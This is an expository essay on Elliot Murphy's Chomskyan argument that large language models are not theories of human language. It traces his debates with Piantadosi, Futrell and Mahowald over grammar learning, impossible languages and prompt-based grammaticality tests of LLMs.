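# Elliot Murphy's case that large language models are not theories of human language, and his dispute with Steven Piantadosi

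## Murphy's position and the Chomskyan ideas behind it

Elliot Murphy is a neuroscientist and linguist who argues that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not explain what people know when they know a language, or how the brain produces it. He works in the tradition of the American linguist Noam Chomsky. His opponent in much of this debate is the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, who regards LLMs as "genuine theories of language" (quoted in Chesi, *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, 2024) and thinks their success refutes Chomsky's approach.

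Murphy came to neuroscience through the study of grammar. He recalls in a book review that, as an English undergraduate at Nottingham, he stumbled on a work of philosophy that called one of Chomsky's theoretical proposals a "real joint of nature". His second book, published in 2012, dealt with the philosophical foundations of biolinguistics, the study of language as part of human biology. On his Bluesky profile he describes himself as a postdoc in neurosurgery at the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston, where he already worked in 2022. His February review of Hickok's *Wired for Words* lists the same department (Murphy, 2026). He studies how the brain builds sentences, and with the psychologist Gary Marcus he has tested language models. He argues in journal papers, letters, short commentaries on other people's articles, social media posts and recorded conversations, including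 a debate with Piantadosi in April 2023. His commentaries tend to be blunter than his papers.

### Generative grammar

Generative grammar, the research programme Chomsky began in the 1950s, describes a language by explicit rules or operations that build its sentences. One of its founding arguments was against statistics. Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. In 1957 he could assume that neither had ever occurred in English, so he concluded that any statistical model would have to reject both as equally remote from English. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, trace the generative school to this argument, but think modern models have made its pessimism about statistics outdated.

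Part of the argument survives, because probability and grammaticality are still different things. GPT-2, an older model, assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" and about 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired". The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common. Testing whether a model has learned grammar therefore requires comparing sentences that differ in grammar and in little else.

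Chomsky made a similar distinction between a speaker's competence and performance. Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is how they use it on a given occasion, including slips caused by tiredness or limited memory. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", for example, the nearby singular "cabinet" can lead speakers to say "is". Futrell and Mahowald cite a figure showing that people produce the right verb in such sentences only about 85% of the time, but no linguist infers that they don't know how English agreement works. Generative linguists want a theory of competence. The distinction also makes LLMs harder to test, because their errors, like people's, don't automatically disprove competence.

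### What the child brings

The standard illustration of grammatical knowledge is the English yes-or-no question. A child who hears "The boy is happy" and "Is the boy happy?" could draw two different rules from the pair:

- Find the first "is" in the string of words and move it to the front.
- Find the verb of the main clause and move that to the front.

Both rules work here, but they give different results for "The boy who is tall is happy", where the first "is" belongs to the description of the boy. Moving that "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the boy who tall is happy?", while moving the main-clause verb produces the correct "Is the boy who is tall happy?" The correct rule depends on structure, meaning how words are grouped into phrases, so a child cannot apply it by counting words.

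Chomsky built the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument from cases like this. Most of what children hear fits both rules, and the sentences that would decide between them are rare, yet children settle on the structural rule. Something in the learner must therefore favour that rule, and Chomsky held that it is innate. He called this innate endowment universal grammar, a language faculty that limits which human languages are possible (Millière, *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024).

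Some of the best support for innateness comes from children whose input was too poor to copy. In *Beyond the data gap* (2026), McDermott-Hinman and Feiman point to a school for the deaf in Nicaragua, where pupils created a sign language from scratch. Each new cohort added grammatical structure that the previous cohort's signing lacked. This is hard to explain if children learn language only by collecting statistics, though it does not establish exactly what the children contributed.

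The usual reply accepts an innate bias towards structure but denies that it is specific to language. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* allows for such a bias on these terms, and adds that some rules of language depend on the order of words rather than on structure. English speakers choose between "a" and "an" by the sound of the next word, whatever phrase that word belongs to. So children must be able to learn both kinds of rule, and must work out from what they hear which kind applies to each phenomenon. The disagreement with Chomsky is over whether the bias towards structure belongs to a dedicated language faculty or to human thinking in general, and the question about the tall boy cannot settle that.

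### Merge

In Chomsky's later work much of the rule system shrinks to a single operation, Merge. It takes two items and forms the set that contains them. It can then apply to its own output, so a speaker can build sentences of any length from a finite vocabulary. In a simplified analysis, Merge combines "is" and "happy" into {is, happy}. Repeated steps build the subject, {the, {boy, {who, {is, tall}}}}. One more step joins the two:

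{ {the, {boy, {who, {is, tall}}}}, {is, happy} }

A set has no order, so no rule that applies to this object can refer to the "first" verb. But the object does have depth. The main-clause "is" sits inside two sets of brackets and the other "is" inside five, so a rule that picks the shallowest one picks correctly. To form the question, Merge combines that "is" with the whole structure, and the speaker pronounces only the higher copy. *Language Design as Information Renormalization* (2017) calls the operation external Merge when the two items are separate and internal Merge when one is already part of the other. Internal Merge is Chomsky's account of displacement, the fact that people often pronounce a word in one place and interpret it in another. On this view, word order arises mostly when a speaker has to put the structure into sound.

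Nobody builds an operation like this into an LLM. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word piece. Its internal numbers are then adjusted to make the one that actually came next more probable, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. Developers usually train the resulting model further to follow instructions. Any grammar in the finished system is there because it helped with prediction.

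### Three claims

Murphy's objections to LLMs contain three claims, which he often makes together but which need different evidence.

One of Murphy's claims is that an LLM is not a theory of language. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) call it "incoherent to claim that LLMs can directly constitute a 'theory of language'". They describe LLMs as "more akin to tools such as generalized Fourier series". A Fourier series adds up simple waves until the sum matches a given curve. With enough waves it will match nearly any curve, so you can't tell from a good match what produced the curve. They argue that LLMs are universal approximators of the same kind. "Incoherent" is a very strong word, since it means that the idea fails before anyone has looked at data. But by writing "directly", they leave room for using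 LLMs to develop or test a theory.

The argument is weak where *Machine yearning* (2026), by Murphy, Morosi and colleagues, describes the capacity of LLMs and their exposure to data as "unbounded". That may be true of neural networks as a class, but any particular LLM has a fixed size and has learned from a finite amount of text. Researchers can test whether it would have learned a language utterly unlike any human one just as easily.

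Murphy's second claim is that LLMs lack the grammatical knowledge that humans have. *Machine yearning* says that LLMs "do not infer grammar the way humans do" and that they "fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure". The first assertion is about how the models learn and the second is about what they end up knowing. They are separate because a model could reach a human-like grammar by learning differently from humans. The same sentence of the paper accepts that LLMs "can surely capture certain statistical regularities" of text, and the 2025 paper has the milder wording that LLMs "have not yet grasped formal language competence". The word "yet" limits that claim to particular models at a particular date. Futrell and Mahowald reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that the models have plainly learned enough structure to use language well, and that the 2025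 paper set them unreasonable tasks.

Murphy's remaining claim concerns the brain. Researchers can feed the same sentences to an LLM and to a person, then use the model's internal activations to predict the person's recorded brain activity, often accurately. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026), Nastase and colleagues suggest that the human language system may have converged on a computational strategy similar to that of LLMs. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, answers that a match between model and brain can constrain hypotheses about mechanism but "does not by itself identify a mechanism". He even finds their case against a simple "boxology" of the cortex persuasive. He calls his own claim narrow, and it is much weaker than saying that LLMs tell us nothing about language. The subtitle of *Machine yearning* makes the stronger claim that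 LLMs "obscure neuroscientific inquiry", which would make them worse than uninformative.

### Why the claims do not stand or fall together

Even if a future LLM had exactly the grammar of an English speaker, and its resemblance to brain activity did reveal a shared mechanism, it could still fail to be a theory of English. A second English speaker also has the grammar and the brain, but nobody would call her a theory of English, because her language would need explaining too. Murphy and his co-authors make this point with an epigraph from Rosenblueth and Wiener, who remarked in 1945 that the best material model of a cat is another cat.

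LLMs could also lack human grammar while the other two claims are false. Theories can be wrong, so an LLM might count as a theory of language that makes bad predictions about certain sentences. And a match with the brain might reveal a mechanism that people and models share, perhaps for predicting the next word, even if the models had missed much of the grammar.

Or Murphy might be right only about the brain. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch can show the same time all day, but that is no evidence that they work the same way inside. Similarly, an LLM could capture English grammar perfectly, and even count as a theory, yet correlate with brain recordings only because the model and the brain respond to the same features of the same sentences.

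Participants in the debate do split along these lines. Futrell and Mahowald deny that language models are a complete theory of language (they say nobody has one), and in their reply they deny that the models have explained language better than linguists have. They are fairly close to Murphy on theories but reject what he says about grammatical knowledge. A new model that handled every sentence correctly would therefore refute only the claim about knowledge.

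### A more absolute position

Some critics on Murphy's side are more extreme than he is. In December 2025 Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, in *Large language models are not about natural language*, declared LLMs "useless for linguistics". Their reasons, which overlap with his, are that LLMs work on strings, need vastly more data than a child, and do not build the structures that determine meaning. Some of their supporting points are weak. They compare the roughly 20 watts used by a human brain with the 70 megawatts used by a cluster of 100,000 processors in Memphis. This sets one brain against an entire data centre and has no bearing on whether a model has learned grammar. They also write that children are "incapable of acquiring linguistic patterns based on linear order". This is false as worded, since English-speaking children learn to say "an" before a vowel sound. The claim needs to be limited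 to the rules that build sentences.

The larger difference between the two groups is what could change their minds. Bolhuis and colleagues conclude that an LLM is not a language system and "in its current probabilistic form, it can never be one". Murphy and colleagues agree in principle with Piantadosi and Francis Mollica's 2022 suggestion that a clever enough learner might recover some aspects of syntax and thought from text alone, but they ask for proof that a model has done so. They admit that mainstream generative linguistics was poorly prepared to predict what LLMs would be able to do, partly because it underestimated how much information about grammar individual words carry. They also want linguists to "utilize" LLMs to study how statistical and symbolic representations interact when people learn and process language.

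## The theoretical argument with Piantadosi

Murphy and Piantadosi argued in print in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, about a model that was not an LLM. In January, Yang and Piantadosi's *One model for the learning of language* presented a computer program that infers the rules of a language from examples. Murphy and the linguist Evelina Leivada objected in a one-page letter to the journal, *PNAS*, which published it in June with a one-page reply. The letter and reply already contain much of the later argument about LLMs.

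### What the 2022 program learns

The learner takes in strings of symbols from some target language. It sees only strings that the language allows and gets no examples of mistakes. It then searches for a short computer program that would produce strings like these, building its candidates from a small stock of operations, such as adding a symbol to the end of a list, removing the first symbol, tossing a weighted coin, or running a program again from inside itself. These operations can express any computation at all, so nothing about human grammar limits the search. The learner ranks its candidates by Bayes' rule:

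P(program | strings) ∝ P(program) × P(strings | program)

P(program) is higher for simpler programs, and P(strings | program) is higher for programs that are more likely to produce the observed strings. The learner returns the programs that score best on both combined.

Suppose the strings are ab, aabb and aaabbb. Every a needs its own b, rather as every "if" in English needs its own "then". A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot produce exactly this language, because it would have to keep count of the a's however many there were. The learner's solution amounts to this:

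1. Write a.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads one time in three. On tails, run the whole program again at this point.
3. Write b.

This produces ab with probability 1/3, aabb with probability 2/9 and aaabbb with probability 4/27. If you put brackets around whatever each run of the program writes, you get something very like a linguist's parse tree:

[a b], [a [a b] b], [a [a [a b] b] b]

Yang and Piantadosi tested their learner on 74 languages, and it learned nearly all of them, often from fewer than ten strings. On the harder pattern abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc, it was almost perfect after about ten strings. A learner that only memorised what it saw would need about 100,000.

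### Strings, not structures

Murphy and Leivada, in *A model for learning strings is not a model of language*, complained that the program "captures only relations between strings, not structures". In *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, Piantadosi and Yang called this a "serious misunderstanding", since a learner without structure could not generalise as theirs does. They were right on this point, because the nested brackets above are structure, and the learner found them without anyone marking them in the data.

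Murphy and Leivada also objected to a comparison with Merge. Yang and Piantadosi had described two of their operations as similar in spirit to Merge, except that "here, they only concatenate", or join one string to the end of another. Merge forms unordered sets, and Murphy and Leivada added that human syntax also needs a way to label each set as a noun phrase, a verb phrase and so on. The operations do differ, but this counts against the learner only if Merge is the correct account of human syntax, which is one of the points the two sides dispute.

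Their remaining objections concerned how realistic the test was:

- **Clean input.** Children hear false starts, repetitions and errors, whereas the program received only grammatical strings. Piantadosi and Yang pointed to their noise model. It assumes that symbols may go missing from the end of a string or get added there, which gives the learner some robustness but is not much like a false start in the middle of a sentence.
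- **One language at a time.** Many children learn two languages at once and must work out which sentence belongs to which. Piantadosi and Yang replied that strings are hugely ambiguous about the process that generated them. That is true, but it is a different kind of ambiguity.
- **Weak results on English.** Murphy and Leivada saw only moderate success on a small fragment of English. Piantadosi and Yang answered that the F score reached 1.0 after a few hundred sentences. An F score combines precision (how much of what the program produces belongs to the language) with recall (how much of the language it produces), and 1.0 is the maximum.
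- **Auxiliaries.** The program could only approximate the English auxiliary system, as in "Judy may have been being given bread". Piantadosi and Yang cited a proof that systems like theirs can learn such things in principle, which does not explain why this one failed in practice.

The program achieved its F score of 1.0 on sequences of parts of speech rather than English words. It received "The delightful accordionist by the old cafe knew that music heals" as "d a n p d a n v t n v". Someone had already sorted the words into nouns, verbs and adjectives, which a child has to do for herself. The score also covered only the 100 most probable strings.

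### "Old men and women"

Murphy and Leivada's best objection was about meaning. In generative grammar a language pairs forms with meanings, so they denied that any learner that ignores meaning is a model of human language. Piantadosi and Yang thought leaving meaning out strengthened their case, because meaning should help a learner and they had solved the harder problem of learning without it.

Murphy gives an example in *Discussion between Elliot Murphy and Michael Levin 1*, a recorded conversation with a biologist, that shows what is wrong with that answer. "Old men and women" is one string with two structures. In [[old men] and women] only the men are old, and in [old [men and women]] everyone is. One grammar might allow "old", any number of times, only in front of a single noun. Another might also allow it in front of the whole phrase "men and women". The two grammars would produce exactly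 the same strings, but only a speaker with the second would know that the women might be old.

No test that checks only strings can distinguish these grammars. If anything, a preference for simple programs would favour the grammar with one fewer rule, which is wrong for English. Leaving out meaning therefore removes the part of the problem that would show which structure the learner had chosen.

Piantadosi and Yang claimed that their model gets the strings right "only by inducing the right latent generative structure". They are more careful in their research article, where they note that the scoring checks the set of strings and "not its latent structure". The article includes a second program for ab, aabb, aaabbb, which writes all the a's and then goes back to supply a b for each. Both sides are therefore partly right, since a learner can find structure in strings alone, but getting the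 strings right does not prove that it has found the structure people use.

### Piantadosi's case for LLMs

In March 2023 Piantadosi circulated a far more ambitious argument, this time about LLMs, and in 2024 he published it as a book chapter, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*.

He begins with what a theory is. Imagine a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance, 1/r, or with the square of distance, 1/r². She could write one equation that covers both:

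F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

She then measures some forces and finds the value of α that fits best. If α is near 0, the data favor the inverse-square law. She has chosen between two theories by fitting a parameter, and Piantadosi sees no sharp line between fitting parameters and choosing theories. He argues that an LLM does the same with billions of parameters. Its architecture covers an enormous space of possible theories of language, and training picks out the one that best predicts the text.

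The obvious difference is that the physicist knows what α means. Piantadosi accepts this, and rewrites his equation to show how a theory can hide in plain sight:

F = (α(r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

The denominator simplifies to r², so the equation is the same as before, but it takes some effort to see which value of α corresponds to which law. Piantadosi thinks an LLM is like this on a vast scale, and that the theory "is certainly in there". But the physicist ends up with a law she can state and apply to a new planet, while someone with a trained LLM has a system that behaves as if it followed some theory and still has to find out what that theory is.

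Chomsky's complaint about LLMs was nearly the opposite, that they explain nothing because they can learn anything. He compared them to a physicist whose theory is "Anything goes". Piantadosi gives the good answer that a trained model performs one specific computation, whatever its architecture could have learned. Architectures that are equally powerful in theory also perform very differently in practice, and researchers can learn from which ones work. The same answer is a fair reply to Murphy's comparison of LLMs with Fourier series.

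Piantadosi argues against innateness on the grounds that LLMs handle grammar even though nobody built into them the innate principles that generative linguists had proposed. Those principles governed pronouns, question formation and much else, and linguists sometimes claimed to have proved that children could not learn language without them. When Piantadosi asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, it moved the correct "is". He adds that the puzzle of how children know which "is" to move arises only if questions are made out of statements, and he doubts that LLMs make them that way.

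How much this shows about children depends on how much text the models need. Piantadosi says that LLMs "essentially lay this issue to rest", but concedes in the same chapter that they train on at least a few thousand times more text than a child hears. He cites research in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words captured most features of syntax, and predicts that models will be able to learn from a child-sized dataset "with small architectural tweaks". If they can, his argument will be much better, though Chomskyans will want to know what the tweaks were. In the abstract of the earlier manuscript, Piantadosi wrote that LLMs undermine "virtually every strong claim" for innateness, but he changed this to "strong claims" in the published version.

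Chomsky also objects that LLMs cannot explain why languages have the form they do: "Why this? Why not that?" Piantadosi replies that Newton's laws don't explain why those laws hold rather than others, and they are still good science. He then asks the same question about Merge. Chomsky and Robert Berwick call it the simplest possible operation, but Piantadosi objects that they never show why it is simpler than, say, a cellular automaton, which is also very simple and can perform any computation. He would look instead to communication, culture and the limits of human memory for the reasons. Those are reasonable places to look, but an LLM does not supply those explanations.

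### The replies

Piantadosi's manuscript drew several replies within months. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) begin with the fact that people learn language from several orders of magnitude less data than LLMs do. They consider this the central mystery that a theory of language learning has to solve. They also hold that a scientific theory must both predict well and offer an explanation people can interpret.

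*Language Models, Theory, and Tools* (Fulton, 2023) recounts a similar point that Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont made with an example from astronomy. The old Earth-centred model predicted the paths of the planets very well. The Sun-centred theory "predicted worse, yet explained far more". This is a good example of why prediction is not enough, but it doesn't show that LLMs are like the Earth-centred model.

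Katzir (2023), in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, argued that LLMs do badly at distinguishing grammaticality from probability, a distinction that any theory of competence must make.

Not all generative linguists rejected Piantadosi's criticism. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Cristiano Chesi calls his dismissal of Chomsky "ruthless, but generative linguists deserve it", and finds partial support for it in the evidence against the poverty of the stimulus. Müller (2025), however, concludes in *Large Language Models* that LLMs are not linguistic theories, good or bad.

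Murphy's own answer in print was brief. It appeared in October 2023 in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, a paper he wrote with Leivada and Vittoria Dentella that was aimed mostly at other researchers. They say the idea that LLMs are good models of human cognition is "simply not substantiated at any level", and cite Rawski and Baumont for the point that prediction is not explanation. They do not address the gravity example.

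Elsewhere in the paper, they set out what would make them take LLMs seriously as a contribution to linguistic theory. An LLM would have to correctly predict that people find one type of sentence harder than another, where no existing theory gave any reason to expect the difference. They knew of no such case in 2023. The challenge is fair because researchers could meet it, but it tests prediction, so their complaint about explanation would still apply to an LLM that passed.

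They also ask why, if LLMs learn the programming language Python as well as they learn English, nobody concludes that LLMs reveal the secrets of Python. One answer is that people designed Python and wrote down its grammar, so it has no such secrets. But the example does show that an LLM's way of learning is not specific to human language.

They cite an experiment by Aditya Yedetore and colleagues, who trained neural networks on transcripts of speech to children. The networks learned the surface statistics well, but on yes-or-no questions they tended to follow the incorrect rule based on word order. This result is more relevant to Piantadosi's claim about innateness than ChatGPT's answers about accordions, because the networks were trained on the kind of speech a child hears.

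In this paper, Murphy and his co-authors also concede that it is "certainly true" that learners can infer hierarchical structure from examples of correct strings alone. But they deny that this would be enough to connect form with meaning. This position is better than the one in the 2022 letter, and it is the one that the example "old men and women" supports.

### Impossible languages

By 2026 the argument had moved to *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints a long article together with short commentaries and a response. Futrell and Mahowald wrote the article, in which they defend LLMs as a source of evidence about language but do not share Piantadosi's wish to discard linguistic theory. Murphy, Paolo Morosi, Leivada and Andrew Nevins replied in *Machine yearning*.

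One of their disputes is about impossible languages, which are invented languages whose rules no human language is thought to use. If an LLM learned these as easily as English, it would be hard to use it to explain why human languages avoid them. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, trained models on altered versions of English and found that every impossible version was harder to learn than real English. They attributed this to the models' inductive biases, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data.

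Murphy and his co-authors think the comparison was unfair, following a criticism by Tim Hunter. To see why, imagine a language that marks singular verbs with the little word "ka", and three rules for where to put it:

- directly after the verb
- exactly four words after the verb
- after the verb's object, however long the object is

Only the four-word rule is impossible, because it counts. Kallini and colleagues compared a counting rule of this sort with a rule like the one that puts "ka" next to the verb. But the counting rule also separates the marker from its verb, and the distance alone might make it harder to learn. A fair test would compare it with the rule about objects, which also puts "ka" at a distance but depends on structure. The counting rule was still harder, but this strong criticism removes the reason for thinking that the models preferred structure to counting.

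Murphy and his co-authors are less convincing when they turn to other experiments. They cite work finding that the probabilities LLMs assign to sentences are an unreliable guide to the syntax the models represent, and a study in which GPT-2's scores did not separate word orders found in real languages from those found in none. Both are reasons to distrust an experiment like Kallini's. But if probabilities are a poor guide to the syntax a model represents, the GPT-2 result can't show that the model lacks the distinction. A word order may also be possible even if no known language uses it.

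In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their response to the commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald question whether an LLM has to fail at impossible languages. They cite a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. If people can do this, the same ability in an LLM does not make it unlike a human. A Chomskyan can answer that people may treat an invented language as a puzzle and solve it with general intelligence rather than the language faculty. The experiment still makes it hard to use success on impossible languages, by itself, as proof that a learner is unlike a human.

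They also correct two other commentators, Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell, who wrote that only two of Kallini's impossible languages were harder to learn than English. They think LLMs have soft preferences where generative linguists expected hard limits. One is a preference for patterns that keep words close together when they help predict each other. This preference could help with many tasks besides language, and it also matches a real feature of how languages are built.

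Yang and Piantadosi had faced the same question in 2022. Their learner mastered some patterns that look nothing like a human language, but they did not see this as a problem. They pointed out that a language with only two sentences would be very easy to learn, but nobody could say much in it. On this view, a language may not exist because it would be of no use to people, even if they could learn it.

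### Learning structure from strings

Futrell and Mahowald's main reply to the sceptics targets an argument they call the "String Statistics Strawman". The argument is roughly that human language has structure, that LLMs learn from the statistics of strings, and that LLMs therefore cannot capture a language, because Chomsky showed in 1957 that such statistics are not enough to do so.

They answer that the kind of data a system learns from does not determine what it can represent. Children learn from a stream of sound, but they can represent more than sounds. Probabilities do not rule out hierarchy either. The program that produced aabb built nested brackets even though it chose each step by a coin toss.

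This refutes the main argument made by Bolhuis and colleagues. It also refutes the title of Murphy and Leivada's 2022 letter, if that title means that a system that learns strings can never learn structure. It weakens *Machine yearning* less, because that paper mainly criticizes what particular models have actually learned.

Futrell and Mahowald have some evidence that a failure like the one Yedetore found may come from how researchers trained the network rather than from what networks can learn. In an earlier experiment, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned an incorrect rule based on word order. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later used the same data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the correct rule, which is based on sentence structure.

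Murphy and his co-authors object to some of this evidence because it concerns the wrong kind of structure. Studies that look inside LLMs often find dependencies, links between pairs of words such as a verb and its subject. *Machine yearning* requires constituents, the nested phrases that Merge builds, and calls dependency grammar "not a viable candidate theory", citing a book co-written by Chomsky. Plenty of linguists use dependency grammar, so this means judging LLMs by one side of an old disagreement in the field. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), Lupyan calls judging LLMs by their fit to a particular theory "self-serving and unscientific".

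Murphy's side has a better case with questions such as "Which book did Mary say that John read?", where "which book" is understood as the object of "read", several words away. Speakers allow this link across some kinds of phrase but not others. A 2025 study of English and Norwegian by Anastasia Kobzeva and colleagues found that language models learned different generalisations about these restrictions than people do. Futrell and Mahowald also cite the study, as part of a research tradition that is making progress, and agree that LLMs do not always generalise as humans do.

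Millière, in another of the commentaries, describes how researchers could find out which procedure a model uses. They would run the model on one sentence with a singular subject and another with a plural subject, then copy the internal activity that seems to encode "plural" into the run with the singular subject. If the model then picks a plural verb, and keeps doing so across many new sentences, that activity does encode the subject's number. The same method can test more complicated grammatical procedures. It would also help with the problem in Piantadosi's gravity example, because it can reveal what some of the parameters mean.

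Even a clear positive result would not satisfy Murphy. In his conversation with Levin, he says that if an LLM arrives at something like linguistic structure, "it's not necessitated. It's by accident." All children end up with structural rules, and he wants a theory that makes this almost inevitable. Merge does so because it builds only structure. An LLM might have learned something else from different data or a different training objective, as the experiments on questions suggest. This is a much better objection than "strings, not structures", and inductive biases are the natural place to look for an answer. If researchers could show that a model's biases lead it to structural rules on any realistic linguistic input, the result would no longer look like an accident.

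Futrell and Mahowald admit that such research could support Chomsky's tradition. They write that it would be "a striking victory for generativism" if LLMs proved to have learned the formal machinery that generative linguists propose, because a learner with few built-in assumptions would have reached the same representations as the linguists. That result would also mean that the machinery did not have to be innate.

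## Tests of language models by Murphy, Marcus and colleagues

Murphy's evidence that LLMs lack human grammar comes mostly from asking them questions. His main study appeared online in February 2025 as *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure are Not Represented by o3*, by Murphy, Leivada, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Gary Marcus. A journal published the final version that December, with "ChatGPT" in place of "o3" in the title and Raquel Montero as a sixth author. Both titles are too broad, because the researchers tested only o3-mini-high, the small version of o3 set to reason for longer. Murphy and colleagues call it OpenAI's "most sophisticated reasoning model", but GPT-5 had been out for nearly four months when the final version appeared.

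### Twenty-six prompts

The researchers gave the model 26 prompts in its chat window, then ran each three more times through OpenAI's API. The first seven were easy, and the model handled them. For example, it counted the r's in "strawberry" and identified whom "they" referred to in a sentence about teachers and professors. It did much worse on the other 19.

In one test, the model judged 16 sentences. It correctly rejected all 11 that the researchers considered ungrammatical, such as "Kim expects Saul to like herself", but it also rejected three of the five they considered grammatical. The researchers explain that one of those three, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", is acceptable if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a robot. They are right, but many people would reject the sentence before thinking of that reading.

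The model also accepted some sentences that it should have rejected. "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" sounds fine but doesn't make sense, because "fewer athletes" calls for a comparison with some other number of people, and "I" is only one person. In "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", the hospital hired the nurse, but there is no verb for what the nurse did to the doctor. Both kinds of sentence are well known because they fool people. The researchers call the first kind a "comparative illusion".

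The most interesting failures came when Murphy, Marcus and colleagues asked the model to write bad sentences. When asked for a complex sentence that was unambiguously ungrammatical, it produced one that was surreal but grammatical. They point out that a person could recite some random words. This is decent evidence that the model confused nonsense with bad grammar, which Chomsky distinguished with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously," a sentence that is grammatical but nonsensical.

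Another of these results is doubtful. When Murphy, Marcus and colleagues asked for a sentence that broke a grammatical rule, the model offered "Who did who see?" They marked this as a failure because they consider the question grammatical, but generative linguists have often treated questions of this form as ungrammatical. In 1973, Chomsky proposed a condition that forbids moving the object "who" to the front past the subject "who".

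Murphy and colleagues collected no human answers to any of these prompts, which is a serious gap, and they admit they would need some before making claims about human-level performance. In a further test, the model had to sort sentences into four grades of acceptability. The researchers took the correct grades from the linguistics literature, and the model put only one of the ten borderline sentences in the borderline group. It rated "The salmon was fast and delicious" fully acceptable, and it would be useful to know how many English speakers would disagree.

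### Glarts

The prompt that has attracted the most attention concerns an invented word, and is easier to follow after an example with ordinary words. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, gives the example "Fish fishermen catch eat worms". It means that fish which fishermen catch eat worms. The sentence is hard to read because it leaves out "which" or "that", as English allows.

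The researchers told o3-mini to pretend that "glart" refers to a group of alien creatures and also to the action of pleasing. If you replace each noun in the fish sentence with "glarts" and each verb with "glart", you get a grammatical sentence with the same structure:

[Fish [fishermen catch]] [eat worms]

[Glarts [glarts glart]] [glart glarts]

It means that aliens pleased by other aliens please some further aliens. The researchers then added one more "glarts" to the end and asked if the result was grammatical. It is not, because the last noun has no grammatical role, as in "Fish fishermen catch eat worms worms". The model answered that it was grammatical. It also accepted a version with three extra "glarts", and drew a tree for it that contained more copies of "glart" than the sentence did.

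This is hard for people too. Readers of the fish sentence know that fishermen catch fish and that fish eat worms, but they know nothing about glarts. The endings don't help much, because -s can mark either a plural noun or a singular verb, so "glarts" could mean "aliens" or "pleases". If each of the six words can be a noun or a verb, there are 64 combinations to consider before grouping the words. For Murphy this is an advantage, because a model can't rely on knowing which words usually go together.

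A wrong answer shows that the model could not reliably parse the string when asked. It might, for example, lack the rule that lets English speakers drop "that", or it might have the rule but lose its place among identical words, as the faulty tree suggests. Testing the fish sentence with an extra "worms" would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that rejected it but accepted the extra "glarts" would probably have the rule. The model did handle "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which has the same structure as the correct glart sentence, although it may have met that well-known example in its training data.

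When people misunderstand a sentence like this, generative linguists attribute the error to performance, not competence. Dentella and colleagues argue that people, unlike models, can get such sentences right on reflection. That may be true of linguists, but it needs to be tested on non-linguists.

Futrell and Mahowald object in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that even they, as professional linguists, are not sure how to answer the question. The prompt leaves unclear whether "glart" takes an object, or whether the one who pleases is the subject. They expect many people would be confused and do badly. They also suspect that a model may use an entirely different system to answer questions about grammar than it uses to write ordinary text.

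Futrell and Mahowald tried the prompt on recent models anyway, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer. It added that the analysis would change if the subject and object of "glart" were the other way round from those of "please". The English verb "like" works this way, so "music pleases me" becomes "I like music". However, the string they quote, "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts", matches neither of the strings in the published paper. It has five words, and on the obvious reading the problem is the -s on the fourth, as in "Fish fishermen catch eats worms". This is an agreement error, not a surplus noun, so Claude passed a slightly different test. Futrell and Mahowald also say that they don't generally approve of judging models by single prompts. Still, an answer this good makes it unlikely that o3-mini's failure reflects a permanent limit of LLMs.

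### Knowing and being able to say

Lupyan criticizes the study much more bluntly in *Large language models have learned to use language*. One prompt asked for a tree diagram "in line with Minimalist syntax", and he calls it absurd to conclude anything about grammar from a failure to draw one. He argues that "what counts is use", and points out that his five-year-old is a highly competent speaker who can't draw a parse tree either.

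He is right about the trees, because drawing one requires knowledge of a particular linguistic theory. Asking whether a sentence is grammatical is more reasonable. Linguists get much of their evidence by asking speakers this, and Lupyan agrees that many adults without training can answer. He adds that in a study he co-wrote, ChatGPT-4 was better than people at such judgments.

His most useful evidence concerns base models, which are LLMs trained only to predict text. Their probabilities already distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, yet the models seem unable to answer explicit questions about grammaticality. In his preliminary tests, they became able to separate grammar from meaning on request after further training on a small set of instructions that included no grammaticality judgments. A model's probabilities can therefore reflect grammar before the model can answer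 questions about it, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the grammar.

Lupyan also ran an informal experiment in which people and GPT-5 wrote sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. Raters found the two sets about equally meaningless. This counts against the idea that LLMs can't separate structure from meaning. But o3-mini had failed at the opposite task, writing an ungrammatical sentence, so it would have been better to give GPT-5 that task.

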